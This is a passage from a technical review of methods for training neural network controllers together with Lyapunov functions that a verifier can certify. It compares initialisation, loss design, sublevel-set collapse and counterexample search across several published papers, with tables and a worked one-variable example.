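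A linear start is not always necessary. Dai and colleagues enlarge the box in stages. They started their pendulum networks from arbitrary weights on the smallest box, and training converged within a few minutes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who train on their full box from the beginning, report frequent failures from random weights. They do not say how often training failed, and they never run their method without its warm-up, so the size of the warm-up's benefit is unknown.

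### Imitation, warm-up and joint training

Ledesma Martin and Pauli train in three phases. They first train the neural controller to copy the LQR controller, minimising the squared difference between the two controllers' actions at random states for 1,000 passes. They then fix the controller and train V on the Lyapunov conditions for 500 passes, with a gradient search for counterexamples every ten passes. In the third phase, they train both networks together for 500 passes and run the verifier. If it finds violations, they add these to the training states and repeat the third phase.

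The first phase determines the control law but not how easily the verifier can bound the network that computes it. The second phase has a clearer purpose, because a random V would push a working controller in arbitrary directions.

The researchers compared six forms of V on the same 177-parameter controller, with five runs each and a limit of 15 minutes per run:

- a fixed quadratic function, with only the controller trained;
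- a plain ReLU network minus its value at the target, whose positivity the verifier has to prove;
- the same kind of network passed through a ReLU, plus a small 1-norm that makes V positive by construction;
- two input-convex networks, whose weights force V to be bowl-shaped, one with an added 1-norm and the other with an added squared norm;
- a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network with built-in limits on how much it can stretch or shrink distances.

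The table gives the averages for the pendulum. After each successful run, the researchers verified larger and larger boxes without retraining. The last column is the average time for this expansion divided by the average growth in the box's half-width, excluding one convex-network run that failed.

| Form of V | Verifier rounds | Phase 2 (s) | Phase 3 (s) | Certified area | Expansion (s per unit) |
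|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quadratic | 1.0 | 11.3 for both phases | | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| Plain ReLU | 5.4 | 7.4 | 93.2 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| ReLU, positive by construction | 9.4 | 5.8 | 152.5 | 24.5 | 8.5 |
| Convex with 1-norm | 5.4 | 9.2 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 8.1 |
| Convex with squared norm | 5.3 | 9.2 | 186.7 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| PLNet | 1.0 | 36.5 | 57.3 | 132.3 | 8.5 |

The PLNet passed the verifier on the first attempt in every run and certified more than twice the area of any other form. It saved little time overall, because a slower second phase offset most of the time saved in the third. Building positivity into a ReLU network did not help by itself. That version needed more rounds than the plain network and certified a smaller area, although results varied widely between runs.

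The fixed quadratic did surprisingly well. Training only the controller against it took about 11 seconds, including the proof, and verification also passed on the first attempt every time. On the path-tracking system it again needed one round, and after expansion its region was more than twice the size of the PLNet's. For a two-variable system, a simple V with a trainable controller is a strong baseline, and papers on more elaborate forms of V should include it.

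Only the expansion column measures verification without training, and it barely changes from row to row. The PLNet, the quadratic and one of the convex networks give the solver a quadratic objective, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli expect to be slower. It made no visible difference here, possibly because a step common to all six rows, such as bounding the physics on every cell, took most of the time. The differences in the third phase probably come from the number of rounds and how slowly each network trains.

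### Pre-training without the solver

Abdelgawad and colleagues start from random weights and replace the linear controller with a cheap first stage of simulation. They use fulfilment priority logic, which scores each goal between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with a power mean,

((f₁ᵖ + … + fₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

With p = −2, the combined score depends mostly on the lowest scores. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.14, whereas their average is 0.5. A batch of simulations therefore scores well only if nearly every run does.

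Each simulation lasts between 1 and 15 steps. The stability score is 0.9 if V fell by 0.01 per step, or fell to zero because it started too low to fall that far, and at most 0.01 if V did not fall at all. A second score rewards performance on the task, such as keeping a pendulum near upright with little effort. Training stops when the average combined score reaches 0.98, or after 200 passes for the pendulum and 80 for a unicycle that follows a circular path.

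The second stage is the method from an earlier paper by Wang, Andersson and Tron, and that method is also the baseline. A mixed-integer solver finds the state with the largest violation, training uses the gradient of that violation to adjust the weights, and the loop repeats until no violation remains. In both arms of the comparison, V is a monotone network that increases along every ray from the target, so its positivity doesn't need to be proved.

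Over five runs, the first stage cut the average total time from 33 minutes 56 seconds to 1 minute 48 seconds on the pendulum (about 95%), and from 4 minutes 1 second to 15 seconds on the unicycle (about 94%). The two arms differed only in the first stage.

The time saved is in training, though, because the baseline calls the solver at every update and a better start means fewer updates. Both arms use the same small networks, so the final proof has the same number of units to encode, and Abdelgawad and colleagues do not time it separately. Yang and colleagues had already removed the solver from the training loop by searching for counterexamples with gradients, so a good start would probably save less time there. Abdelgawad and colleagues also do not compare their first stage with an LQR start, which takes even less computation.

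Controllers trained with the first stage also settled the pendulum faster, in 13.8 seconds on average instead of 60.6, and used less than a quarter of the control effort. A control law that reaches the target faster may satisfy the decrease condition by a larger margin and so be easier to verify, but the experiment did not measure that.

### A V with a single minimum

Random initialisation can also give V the wrong shape. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how this stalls training in continuous time. Suppose V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), where x is a single state variable. V has extra valleys away from x = 0, and its slope is zero at the bottom of each one, so no controller can make V decrease there. Training still pushes the controller to decrease V elsewhere, which steers some states into the wrong valley. The usual loss penalises only increases in V, so the loss can reach zero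 while the system sits at the wrong point.

PolarNet prevents this by writing V as ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. The gradient of V is 2JᵀΨ(x), where J is the Jacobian of Ψ. Because J is invertible, the gradient is zero only where Ψ is zero, which happens only at the target. Ψ has four layers, each of which leaves half of the state variables unchanged, multiplies the other half by the exponential of one small network's output, and adds a second network's output.

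Zhong and colleagues tested PolarNet on two synthetic two-variable systems, using a different published training method for each. Controllers trained with the earlier form of V left many simulated states away from the target, while those trained with PolarNet stabilised the system. The researchers designed these systems to expose the problem, and they judged success by 36 simulated trajectories per controller, without a formal verifier.

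PolarNet may well make verification harder. For two state variables, it has 192 tanh units across eight small networks, plus exponentials and products, whereas the Lyapunov function that Dai and colleagues verified for a six-variable quadrotor has 24 leaky ReLU units. PLNet has nearly the same structure as PolarNet, the squared length of an invertible map, but uses ReLU units, which a mixed-integer solver can encode exactly. PLNet dates from 2024, which makes it hard to accept Zhong and colleagues' claim that PolarNet is the first architecture to guarantee a single critical point.

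## Writing a loss that penalises violations of the Lyapunov condition

Training minimises a single number, the loss. It should be zero when the Lyapunov conditions hold and positive when they fail, and the optimiser should be able to use its gradient to adjust each weight to reduce the violation. The usual building block is the hinge max(z, 0), which is the same function as the ReLU. For a condition z ≤ 0, the hinge equals the size of the violation where the condition fails and zero where it holds.

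### The Lyapunov risk

The V in *Neural Lyapunov Control* is a plain tanh network, so training has to enforce all the Lyapunov conditions. The ideal cost takes the worst state in the domain:

max over x of [max(−V(x), 0) + max(∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)), 0)] + V(x*)².

The terms penalise a negative V, a V that rises along the motion, and a V that is not zero at the target. Finding the worst state requires a global search, which the paper leaves to the SMT solver. Training uses an average over N sampled states instead, the empirical Lyapunov risk:

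(1/N) Σ [max(−V(xᵢ), 0) + max(∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, u(xᵢ)), 0)] + V(x*)².

Any true Lyapunov function, paired with its controller, has zero risk. But zero risk does not guarantee a Lyapunov function, even with unlimited samples, because a V that is zero everywhere also has zero risk and does not prove stability. The solver would reject this V and return counterexamples, but training on them would change nothing because the risk at those states is already zero. Even so, the paper reports that training from random weights quickly found usable functions.

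### Two hinges, and a choice between average and worst case

Dai and colleagues work in discrete time, and their V is zero at the target by construction. That leaves two conditions, each with its own hinge:

η₁(x) = max(ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁ − V(x), 0),

η₂(x) = max(V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0).

The first hinge penalises V when it falls below a fixed fraction ε₁ of the 1-norm term already in V. This condition replaces the strict inequality V > 0, which a mixed-integer solver cannot handle. It also rules out the zero function, because R is constructed so that it cannot shrink to zero.

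The two conditions fail at different states, so the paper uses a separate training set for each, X₁ and X₂. The loss is |η₁(X₁)|ₚ + |η₂(X₂)|ₚ, where |·|ₚ is the p-norm of the list of violations. With p = 1 it is the average violation, and every violating state has equal weight in the gradient. With p = ∞ only the worst state counts. The paper also suggests p = 4 as a smooth compromise, in which a state with twice the violation has eight times the weight in the gradient.

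Any of these norms can overfit, because gradient descent may remove the violations in the training set and create larger ones elsewhere. Dai and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which has no training set and minimises the worst violations over the whole box:

min over the weights of ( max over x in B of [ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁ − V(x)] + max over x in B of [V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x)] ).

The loss needs no hinge because both expressions are zero at the target, so neither maximum can be negative. For each update, a mixed-integer solver finds the state that maximises each expression. The method then freezes the solver's binary variables and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. This leaves a set of linear equations As = b, and the maximum is cᵀA⁻¹b + d, where A, b, c and d depend on the weights. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate this formula. The gradient is valid as long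 as a tiny change in the weights does not change the binary variables or which constraints hold with equality.

Dai and colleagues compared the average computation times of the two methods on fairly small boxes:

| System | Growing training set | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The first two rows are averages over ten runs, but the 948-second average excludes two runs that timed out after six hours. The last row is based on three runs. On the 2D quadrotor, the min-max loss fell steadily, while the training-set loss fluctuated wildly. Dai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which would matter more with twelve state variables than with two, but they call the comparison inconclusive. The times include both solving and training, so they don't show whether either loss produced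 networks that were easier to verify.

### A loss for the sublevel set

Both of these losses penalise violations throughout the box. Yang and colleagues require the decrease only inside the sublevel set S, so their loss has to ignore states where V is at least ρ. They define the failure to decrease as

F(x) = V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x),

and H as the distance by which the next state leaves the box, summed over the state variables. The loss at a state is

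L(x) = ReLU(min(ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(x(t+1)), ρ − V(x))).

The sum is zero only if V falls and the next state stays inside the box, and c₀ > 0 sets the relative weight of these two requirements. The inner ReLU stops a large decrease in V from offsetting the penalty for leaving the box. The condition also holds if V(x) ≥ ρ, in which case the second argument of the minimum is zero or negative and the loss is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that L is zero throughout the box exactly when their single-step condition holds there.

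The full training loss sums L over the counterexamples found so far, then adds a term that enlarges S and a penalty on the size of the weights. Systems with an observer need one more term, the distance between the observer's prediction of the next state and the true next state. Yang and colleagues report that training easily diverges without it, but they give no figures.

### An example with one gain

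Take the system x(t+1) = x + 0.1u with a single state variable, the controller u = −kx and V(x) = x². The required decrease is 10%, ρ is 1 and the box is [−1.2, 1.2], so S contains the states between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.1k, which gives

F(x) = ((1 − 0.1k)² − 0.9)x².

With k = 0.3, F(x) is 0.0409x², which is positive everywhere except at the target. The controller is too weak and reduces V by only about 6% per step. The next state is always in the box, so H is zero.

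| State x | F(x) | ρ − V(x) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1.05 | 0.045 | −0.103 | 0 |

The state x = 1.05 violates the decrease condition by more than the other two states do, but its loss is zero because it lies outside S.

Training can also change V if we write V(x) = ax² and start from a = 1. At x = 0.9, the loss has slope −0.157 in k and 0.033 in a, so a gradient step raises k and slightly lowers a. Only the change in k can remove the violation. At the current k, F(x) is 0.0409ax², so changing a rescales the violation but cannot remove it while a is positive. The violation disappears when (1 − 0.1k)² is at most 0.9, which holds for k between about 0.52 and 19.5. Above that range, the controller overshoots too far.

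Changing the shape of V could also remove the violation, though this isn't possible if V must be quadratic. With V(x) = x⁴ and k = 0.3, V falls by 11.5% per step, although the system moves exactly as before.

The loss has a weakness at x = 0.99. The smaller argument there is ρ − V, which does not depend on k, so a gradient step raises a and does not change the controller. This pushes the state out of S instead of correcting the motion. With k = 0.3 and a = 1, this happens at every state in S beyond about 0.98.

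### When the sublevel set shrinks to almost nothing

If this continues, training can lower the loss without improving the controller. With a = 10,000 and k still 0.3, S contains only the states within 0.01 of the target. V violates the decrease condition at every state in S except the target, but S takes up less than 1% of the box. On a grid of training states spaced 0.05 apart, starting from the target, the only state in S is the target itself, so the loss is exactly zero.

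The average loss over the box shrinks along with S, but the largest loss stays at about 0.039 for every a above 0.7, and only its location moves towards the target. A solver that searches the whole box would still find it. A gradient search that starts outside S may miss it, because the loss is flat there and gives the search no direction. Li and colleagues search with an objective that has no outer hinge, min(∇V · f, V − c′, c − V), where c′ and c are the lower and upper thresholds of the ring they verify. Outside the ring, the slope of this objective leads the search back in.

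How easily S can collapse depends on how the method sets ρ. Shi and colleagues fix ρ at 1, so making V larger everywhere is enough to collapse S. In Yang and colleagues' method, ρ is a multiple of the lowest value of V on the faces of the box. Rescaling V therefore rescales ρ and leaves S unchanged, but S can still become thin. For example, on the box [−1, 1]², V(x) = x₁² + 1,000,000x₂² has its lowest face value, 1, at x₁ = ±1. With ρ near 1, S is only about 0.002 wide in the x₂ direction. A small S does not lower a loss that covers the whole box, although the sublevel sets can still fit the box badly.

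*Neural Lyapunov Control* was the earliest of these papers to add a term for the size of the region. The printed term is

(1/N) Σ (‖xᵢ‖₂ − αV(xᵢ)),

where α is a tunable constant. Its stated purpose is to regulate how quickly V rises with distance from the target. As printed, however, the norm ‖xᵢ‖₂ does not depend on any weight, so the gradient simply raises V at every sample. Squaring the difference would pull V towards ‖x‖₂/α, whose level sets are circles or spheres, and this fits the stated purpose better. Round level sets would also suit the paper's domains, which Yang and colleagues list as balls for the pendulum and the path-tracking task. The paper illustrates the effect on one example, where adding the term produced a different controller and a larger region.

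Yang and colleagues lower V at chosen states instead. They pick candidate states that S should cover and add

Σ ReLU(V(x_cand)/ρ − 1),

which is zero once every candidate is inside S. The candidates should spread in all directions, but an irregular scatter would pull the shape of S in conflicting ways and make the decrease condition harder to satisfy. Yang and colleagues therefore take them from a single level set of a reference function, the quadratic V that comes with the LQR controller. Once S has reached a reasonable size, they can also draw candidates from just outside it.

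In the one-variable example, candidates at ±1.05 keep this term positive until a falls to about 0.907. While k is too small, lowering a brings more violating states into S and raises the loss on the decrease condition. The combined loss is zero only if a is at most 0.907 and k is at least about 0.52, so training can no longer reach zero loss without correcting the controller.

Shi and colleagues avoid the need for a reference function. They draw random states from the box and count the fraction with V below ρ. If the fraction is under a chosen target, the loss gains the term

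(λ/n) Σ max(V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε, 0),

where n is the number of random states, λ is a weight (0.1 in their runs) and ε is 10⁻⁴. The formula printed in the paper has V + ρ − ε inside the hinge, which would penalise every state, including those deep inside S. The accompanying text describes a penalty on V above ρ − ε, and the version here follows the text. With a target of 0.6, the term would switch on in the example when a exceeds 1.93.

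The target fraction is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system, and they make it as large as training allows. They use 0.6 to 0.9 for the two-variable systems and 0.1 for the others. The verified region can still be much smaller than the target. For the 2D quadrotor with full state feedback, it has a volume of 54.39, about 1% of the box. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues report a run without their loss term for enlarging the region.

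### An equation in place of an inequality

Li and colleagues start training with a loss that does not reward a small region. It comes from a theorem by Zubov, which characterises the region of attraction exactly. Suppose V is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, approaches 1 at the region's edge and falls at a prescribed rate. Then that region is the entire region of attraction. Li and colleagues prescribe the rate

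∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) = −a(1 + V(x))(1 − V(x))‖x‖ᵖ,

where a and p are positive constants, and they penalise the squared difference between the two sides. An inequality accepts any V that falls fast enough, whereas this equation allows only one rate of decrease at each state.

Another term compares V(x) with a value estimated from a simulated trajectory. Simulating each trajectory until it converges would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate about 50 one-millisecond steps and use V at the end point to account for the rest. If the trajectory converges, the estimate is below 1, so raising V(x) to exclude x from S increases the loss. A separate term holds the function V fixed and trains the controller to lower its value. Two more keep V near zero at the target and near 1 on the faces of a box twice as large. Li and colleagues report that the equation works better with a small weight, possibly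 because a large one makes the loss harder to minimise.

A second stage trains on counterexamples with the plain hinge max(∇V · f, 0). This hinge has no ρ − V argument, so raising V at a counterexample does not by itself reduce the loss. A further term keeps V at the target near its earlier value and V on the faces of the box near 1, to stop the level sets from moving much.

Li and colleagues tested parts of this procedure on the cartpole and the 2D quadrotor. With the counterexample stage alone, no run succeeded, even when judged only by simulated trajectories. With the first stage alone, every run passed the simulation test, but a gradient search still found violations. With the full procedure, the gradient search found no violations in any run, and every cartpole run also passed formal verification. No run succeeded when they kept both stages but chose the training states at random.

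The Zubov loss is therefore not sufficient by itself. Its own contribution is unclear, because no run combined the guided choice of states with an ordinary hinge loss in the first stage.

### Safety margins

A hinge loss has no gradient once its condition holds, so training can stop at a controller that barely satisfies it. In the one-variable example, training from k = 0.3 would stop near k = 0.52, although any larger gain up to 1 would leave the verifier a larger margin.

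We can compute the size of this effect with interval bounds. On a piece [p, q] of positive states, the upper bound on the next state is q − 0.1kp. The verifier can prove a 10% decrease if (q − 0.1kp)² is at most 0.9p², so q/p can be at most 0.9487 + 0.1k. The table gives the number of pieces needed to cover the states from 0.01 to 1.

| Gain k | Decrease to prove | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97 |
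| 0.6 | 10% | 533 |
| 0.52 | 10% | 6,742 |
| 0.52 | 5% | 175 |

Linear bounds would describe this linear controller exactly, so a stronger verifier that used them would need less work than the table shows. Still, the network that only just satisfies the hinge takes by far the most work to verify. In the last row, verifying a smaller decrease than the one used in training avoids most of that work.

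A constant margin m in the hinge max(F + m, 0) does not suit the Lyapunov condition well, because F is always zero at the target. With k = 1, F is −0.09x², so a margin of 10⁻⁴ would keep penalising states within about 0.033 of the target even though they satisfy the condition. Training for a larger κ than the one to be verified gives a margin proportional to V, which, like F, is zero at the target.

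Shi and colleagues add their ε of 10⁻⁴ in a different place, to the whole violation before the outer hinge. They define the violation almost as Yang and colleagues do, as the smaller of ρ − V and a sum of hinges. Inside S, both are zero or positive, so the violation cannot become negative however fast V falls, and ε only adds a constant to the loss. Just outside S, ε pushes V up to at least ρ + ε. As printed, the formula therefore gives a margin on the edge of S but none on the decrease. The paper does not include an experiment that varies ε.

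A margin would also help when the solver has a numerical tolerance. For example, dReal can return a state where V does decrease, but by less than the tolerance. *Neural Lyapunov Control* points out that such false counterexamples are harmless extra samples. They cannot make the final proof wrong, but the hinge is zero there, so training on them does not change the networks and the solver may return them again. The paper reduces the problem by choosing a very small tolerance.

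### Why zero loss does not tighten the verifier's bounds

A loss of zero at the training states does not guarantee that the Lyapunov condition holds between them. If F equals −m at a sampled state and changes by at most K per unit of distance, it stays negative at every state closer than m/K. A plain hinge loss can be zero even when m is zero, in which case this bound guarantees nothing about nearby states.

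More samples would close this gap but would not tighten the verifier's bounds, because the loss depends on the weights only through the networks' outputs, while the bounds depend on the weights themselves. The two-unit and four-unit networks for u = −x therefore have the same loss at every state, although the bounds on the four-unit network are much wider.

Gradient descent on such a loss does not favour shrinking weights whose effects cancel. To favour the network with tighter bounds, the loss needs a term that depends directly on the weights, such as the weight penalty of Yang and colleagues or the certified bounds that Shi and colleagues train on.

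## Finding the states to train on

Training reduces violations only at the states where it evaluates the loss. Wu and colleagues report that training on a fixed set of uniformly random states fails to produce a V that passes verification.

One reason is that the sublevel set S can fill very little of the box. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the region at the end of cartpole training filled about 0.6% of the box. A thousand states drawn uniformly from the box would include about six from that region. For the 2D quadrotor, they would include one or two.

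### The counterexample-guided loop

Most joint training methods therefore search for violations as they go:

1. Start with a controller, often a copy of the LQR controller, and a first version of V.
2. Search the box for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions.
3. Add those states to the training set.
4. Update both networks for a while to lower the loss on that set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds nothing.

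If a verifier searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and finds none, it has proved that the conditions hold in the region it searched. A gradient search can miss violations, so the verifier still has to run after the search finds none.

### Solvers as the source of counterexamples

*Neural Lyapunov Control* gets its counterexamples from the SMT solver dReal. dReal can return any state that violates the Lyapunov conditions or comes within its tolerance of violating them, so the violation may be tiny.

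The solver's running time limits this approach. When Wu and colleagues reran the method on a pendulum with a torque limit, it took 519 seconds on average and succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 28 seconds and 100% without the torque limit. On the cartpole, one run completed 167 solver calls in its two-hour time limit, about 43 seconds per round, without producing a proof. On PVTOL, a planar drone with six state variables, a run completed 394 calls in 24 hours and also produced no proof.

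Dai and colleagues pose the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that maximises the violation, so each call returns the worst state in the box. The solver works through a tree of smaller problems and may find a violating state at any node. Dai and colleagues also add these states to the training set, so one call can supply many counterexamples. But early in training, when violations are common, the solver still has to prove that its answer is the worst one, even though that proof isn't yet needed for training.

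### Gradient search

Projected gradient descent skips the proof. It starts from a batch of random states and moves each one repeatedly in the direction that increases the violation:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the violation, α is the step size and clip moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest face. Some versions step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The search needs only gradients, so a graphics processor can run it on thousands of states at once.

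The search can also miss violations that fill the whole sublevel set. In the earlier one-variable example with gain k = 0.3, V(x) = x² and ρ = 1, every state in S except the target violates the decrease condition. A search that starts at x = 0.22 with steps of 0.05 climbs to 0.97 and then jumps to 1.02, which is outside S. The loss and its slope are both zero there, so the search stops moving. If it keeps only its final state, it returns no violation. Smaller steps and many starting states make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

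### Gradient search with a solver as backup

Wu and colleagues use gradient search for nearly all of the training and call a MILP solver only occasionally. They first train V alone against the initial controller, with gradient search as the only source of counterexamples. Then each joint update uses three groups of states:

- a random sample from a buffer, which starts as random states from the box and collects past gradient-search counterexamples;
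- the new counterexamples from a gradient search that starts at fresh random states;
- every counterexample that the MILP solver has ever returned.

After a fixed number of updates, the solver checks the whole condition. If the check fails, its counterexamples join the permanent group and training resumes. To save time, the solver can recheck only the cells of the box that failed last time and return to the full check once those pass.

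Wu and colleagues also ran their method without gradient search and, separately, with dReal instead of the MILP solver. The table gives average running times, including verification, and the share of runs that succeeded.

| System | *Neural Lyapunov Control* | MILP only | Gradient search and dReal | Gradient search and MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 519 s, 20% | over 300 s, 80% | 6.0 s, 100% | 8.1 s, 100% |
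| Path tracking | 151 s, 80% | over 550 s, 10% | 421 s, 60% | 9.8 s, 100% |
| Cartpole | none in 2 hours | not reported | none in 2 hours | 0.9 hours, 100% |
| PVTOL | none in 24 hours | not reported | none in 24 hours | 13 hours, 100% |

The "MILP only" column isolates the effect of gradient search, which cut total time by a factor of more than 35 on the pendulum and more than 50 on path tracking. The verified regions were also larger (61 versus 42 on the pendulum). *Neural Lyapunov Control* is less directly comparable because it works in continuous time with a linear controller and covers smaller domains.

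The PVTOL result needs correcting because Yang and colleagues found that the released code had checked only part of the box. They also found that the corrected code could not finish training on PVTOL. The largest system for which the method has a sound result is therefore the cartpole, which has four state variables.

### Gradient search alone

Yang and colleagues remove the solver from the training loop. Each round has two gradient searches. The first moves states along the faces of the box to find the lowest value of V there, which sets ρ. The second looks for states that violate the single-step condition for that ρ. It adds all its states to a growing training set, and the networks train on that set for several passes before the next round.

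Verification happens only after training. The paper describes this as running the verifier once, but it also uses bisection to find the largest ρ that passes, which takes several verifier runs for one trained network. The proof took 39 seconds for path tracking and 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor with full state feedback. The paper gives no training times, so I can't tell how much time the less compute-intensive search saved overall.

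### Which counterexamples to keep

Keeping every counterexample in the training set makes each pass slower than the last, but if old ones are discarded, earlier violations can return. Wu and colleagues add that training only on counterexamples can distort V and the controller in parts of the box that the set leaves out. They sample randomly from the buffer, which keeps the number of buffered states per update fixed and covers the box broadly.

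Li and colleagues sort their buffer by the size of the violation and keep only the largest, up to a fixed number. This favors states far from the target, because V and its violations both shrink near it. In the one-variable example, the violation at x = 0.9 is 81 times the violation at x = 0.1, so a full buffer would drop x = 0.1 first, although a violation at either state is enough to break the proof. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving a small sublevel set around the target out of the proof.

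### Growing the box

Training methods often start with a small box because a counterexample search over a large one returns many states that no controller could yet stabilise. Li and colleagues expand their box to the farthest states that converging trajectories reach in simulation, then scale it by a constant factor. The factor lets the box grow even when trajectories head straight for the target and never leave the current box, as may happen on simple systems. If no trajectory converges for many iterations, they enlarge the box by hand.

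The cartpole box grew from ±0.4 in each variable to ±4.8 in one, ±3.6 in another and ±13.2 in the other two, roughly 118,000 times the starting volume. Li and colleagues chose most of their starting boxes with little tuning. The quadrotor's starting box was 0.4 times as wide in each direction as Yang and colleagues' box.

### Sampling guided by Zubov's theorem

Random sampling gets worse as the box grows, because S fills a smaller fraction of it. Li and colleagues instead use the shape of V to choose states. Their loss trains V to approach 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, as in Zubov's theorem, so a partly trained V gives an estimate of the edge's location.

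For half of each batch, a gradient search pushes random states to where V is below a threshold c slightly less than 1, inside the estimated region. For the other half, it pushes states towards V = 1, at or beyond the region's edge. Li and colleagues argue that training needs both, because training only on outside states can collapse the region onto the target, and training only on inside states does not push it to grow.

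They use this sampling in the first of their two training stages. The second is an ordinary counterexample loop with gradient search, which stops after several rounds without a counterexample. They compared the whole method with earlier ones over five runs per system. The table gives the average volume of the region, next to the best average among the earlier methods.

| System | Best earlier region | Li and colleagues | Ratio | How they checked the region |
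|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | Formal proof |
| Double integrator | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, large torque | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, large limit | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, small limit | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | Formal proof |
| Cartpole | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | Formal proof |
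| PVTOL | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | Gradient search |
| 2D quadrotor | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000 | Gradient search |
| Ducted fan | none | 43,100 | | Gradient search |
| 3D quadrotor | none | 1.17 billion | | Simulation |

Their method succeeded in every run, according to the check in the last column. The earlier cartpole result comes from Shi and colleagues' method, which succeeded in one run out of five. On three of the two-variable systems, the gain is between 2.3 and 3.8 times, which is below the range of 5 to 150,000 times given in the abstract.

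Much of the quadrotor's large gain in region size must come from using a larger box. The box of Yang and colleagues has a volume of about 2,714, so no method that stays inside it could certify a larger region, and the new region is more than 2,000 times as large as that entire box. The new region also has no formal proof of convergence, whereas Yang and colleagues proved theirs.

The pendulum volumes also count some physical positions more than once. The final box allows angles up to 30 radians, nearly five full turns from upright, and speeds up to 120 radians per second. One full turn covers an area of only about 1,508 in this box, so around half of the 2,947 must lie more than half a turn from upright. The pendulum's physics repeats with every turn, so these states add little for a user who doesn't care how often the pendulum has spun. The ±12 box of Yang and colleagues also covers more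 than one turn, though fewer.

Training took between 15 and 51 minutes on the two-variable systems, 2.1 hours on the cartpole and 4.9 hours on the 2D quadrotor. The counterexample stage took at most about a sixth of that time on the two-variable systems but two-thirds of it on the quadrotor. So gradient search takes little computation per state, but removing the counterexamples it finds becomes slow as the number of state variables grows.

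### Stopping at 1% violations

Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, apply the same kind of loop to systems whose physics changes while they run, such as a rocket that loses mass as it burns fuel. The controller and V both receive a measured parameter p as an extra input. Since V now depends on p, the decrease condition gains a term for the parameter's own rate of change:

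∂V/∂x · f + ∂V/∂p · dp/dt ≤ −k₃‖x‖²,

where k₃ is a positive constant. The left side is linear in dp/dt. If the condition holds at the corners of the allowed range of dp/dt, it holds everywhere between them. A system with three parameters has eight corners to check at each pair of x and p.

The controller first learns to imitate a set of LQR controllers, one for each of several parameter values. The first stage then uses gradient search over states and parameters together to find violations across the whole region of interest, and trains on them. This stage ends when fewer than 1% of the sampled states violate the condition and the buffer has not grown for 100 iterations. The 1% allowance lets it finish even if training cannot remove every violation.

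The second stage empties the buffer and concentrates on the states where V is at most ρ for every value of p. Finding the largest V over all p would need another search, so the researchers take the maximum over a grid, with 10 points for a pendulum and 27 for a quadrotor, or only three values per parameter. A grid can only underestimate the maximum, so the set may include states where V exceeds ρ for some p. A second loss term enlarges the set by lowering V at random states. It has no hinge, so it also lowers V at states already in the set. Training ends when violations are again below 1% and the set has stopped growing.

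Niloy and colleagues tested the results with a million gradient-search states per system. About 1% of these, or around 10,000 states, still violated the condition by more than 0.001. The search steers states towards violations, so the 1% does not measure the share of the region's volume that fails, which is unknown. Simulations from a million states inside the set and another million from the whole region all converged, but each system faced only one parameter trajectory. They did not attempt a formal proof because existing verifiers do not directly support a set defined by a maximum over p. A proof of this condition would fail anyway because the set contains known violations.

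### Are cheap counterexamples enough?

Yang and colleagues claim that counterexamples that take little compute to find, together with regularisation, are enough to train networks that a verifier can certify afterwards. Their results support this for systems with up to eight state variables, counting estimation errors. Li and colleagues trained cartpole controllers without a solver, and every run passed formal verification afterwards. This also supports the claim, but not independently, because the two papers share an author and use the same verifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced gradient search with the solver alone, training became much slower and succeeded less often.

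The training search can miss violations. On the 3D quadrotor, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples with longer searches and more restarts, even after a prolonged second stage. Small violations can also remain after training on the systems that they did verify. Their verifier searches again inside the pieces of the box that it cannot prove, where a gradient search is more likely to find a violation, and then narrows the range of V to exclude any it finds. A training search that finds no violations is therefore a reason to start the verifier, but violations may still remain.

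None of these searches measures how loose the verifier's bounds are, so training can stop with networks that satisfy the condition everywhere but still take days to verify. Li and colleagues' 2D quadrotor, which passed every gradient search but not the full proof, may be an example. They blame loose bounds on the products in the continuous-time condition, so the training method may not be the main cause.

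Yang and colleagues penalized large weights specifically to make verification easier, but they do not report a run without the penalty. Their success is evidence for combining the penalty with counterexamples, but it doesn't show what the counterexamples would have achieved alone. After Shi and colleagues trained on whole subregions, the proof for the lidar quadrotor became much shorter, which suggests that a lot of looseness had remained.

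Counterexamples that take more computation to find would not fix this either, because the worst state from a MILP solver enters the same kind of loss as a state from a gradient search. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would train the same networks from the same initialization with each source of counterexamples and then time the proof over the same region.

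## Limiting the controller's sensitivity with weight penalties and Lipschitz bounds

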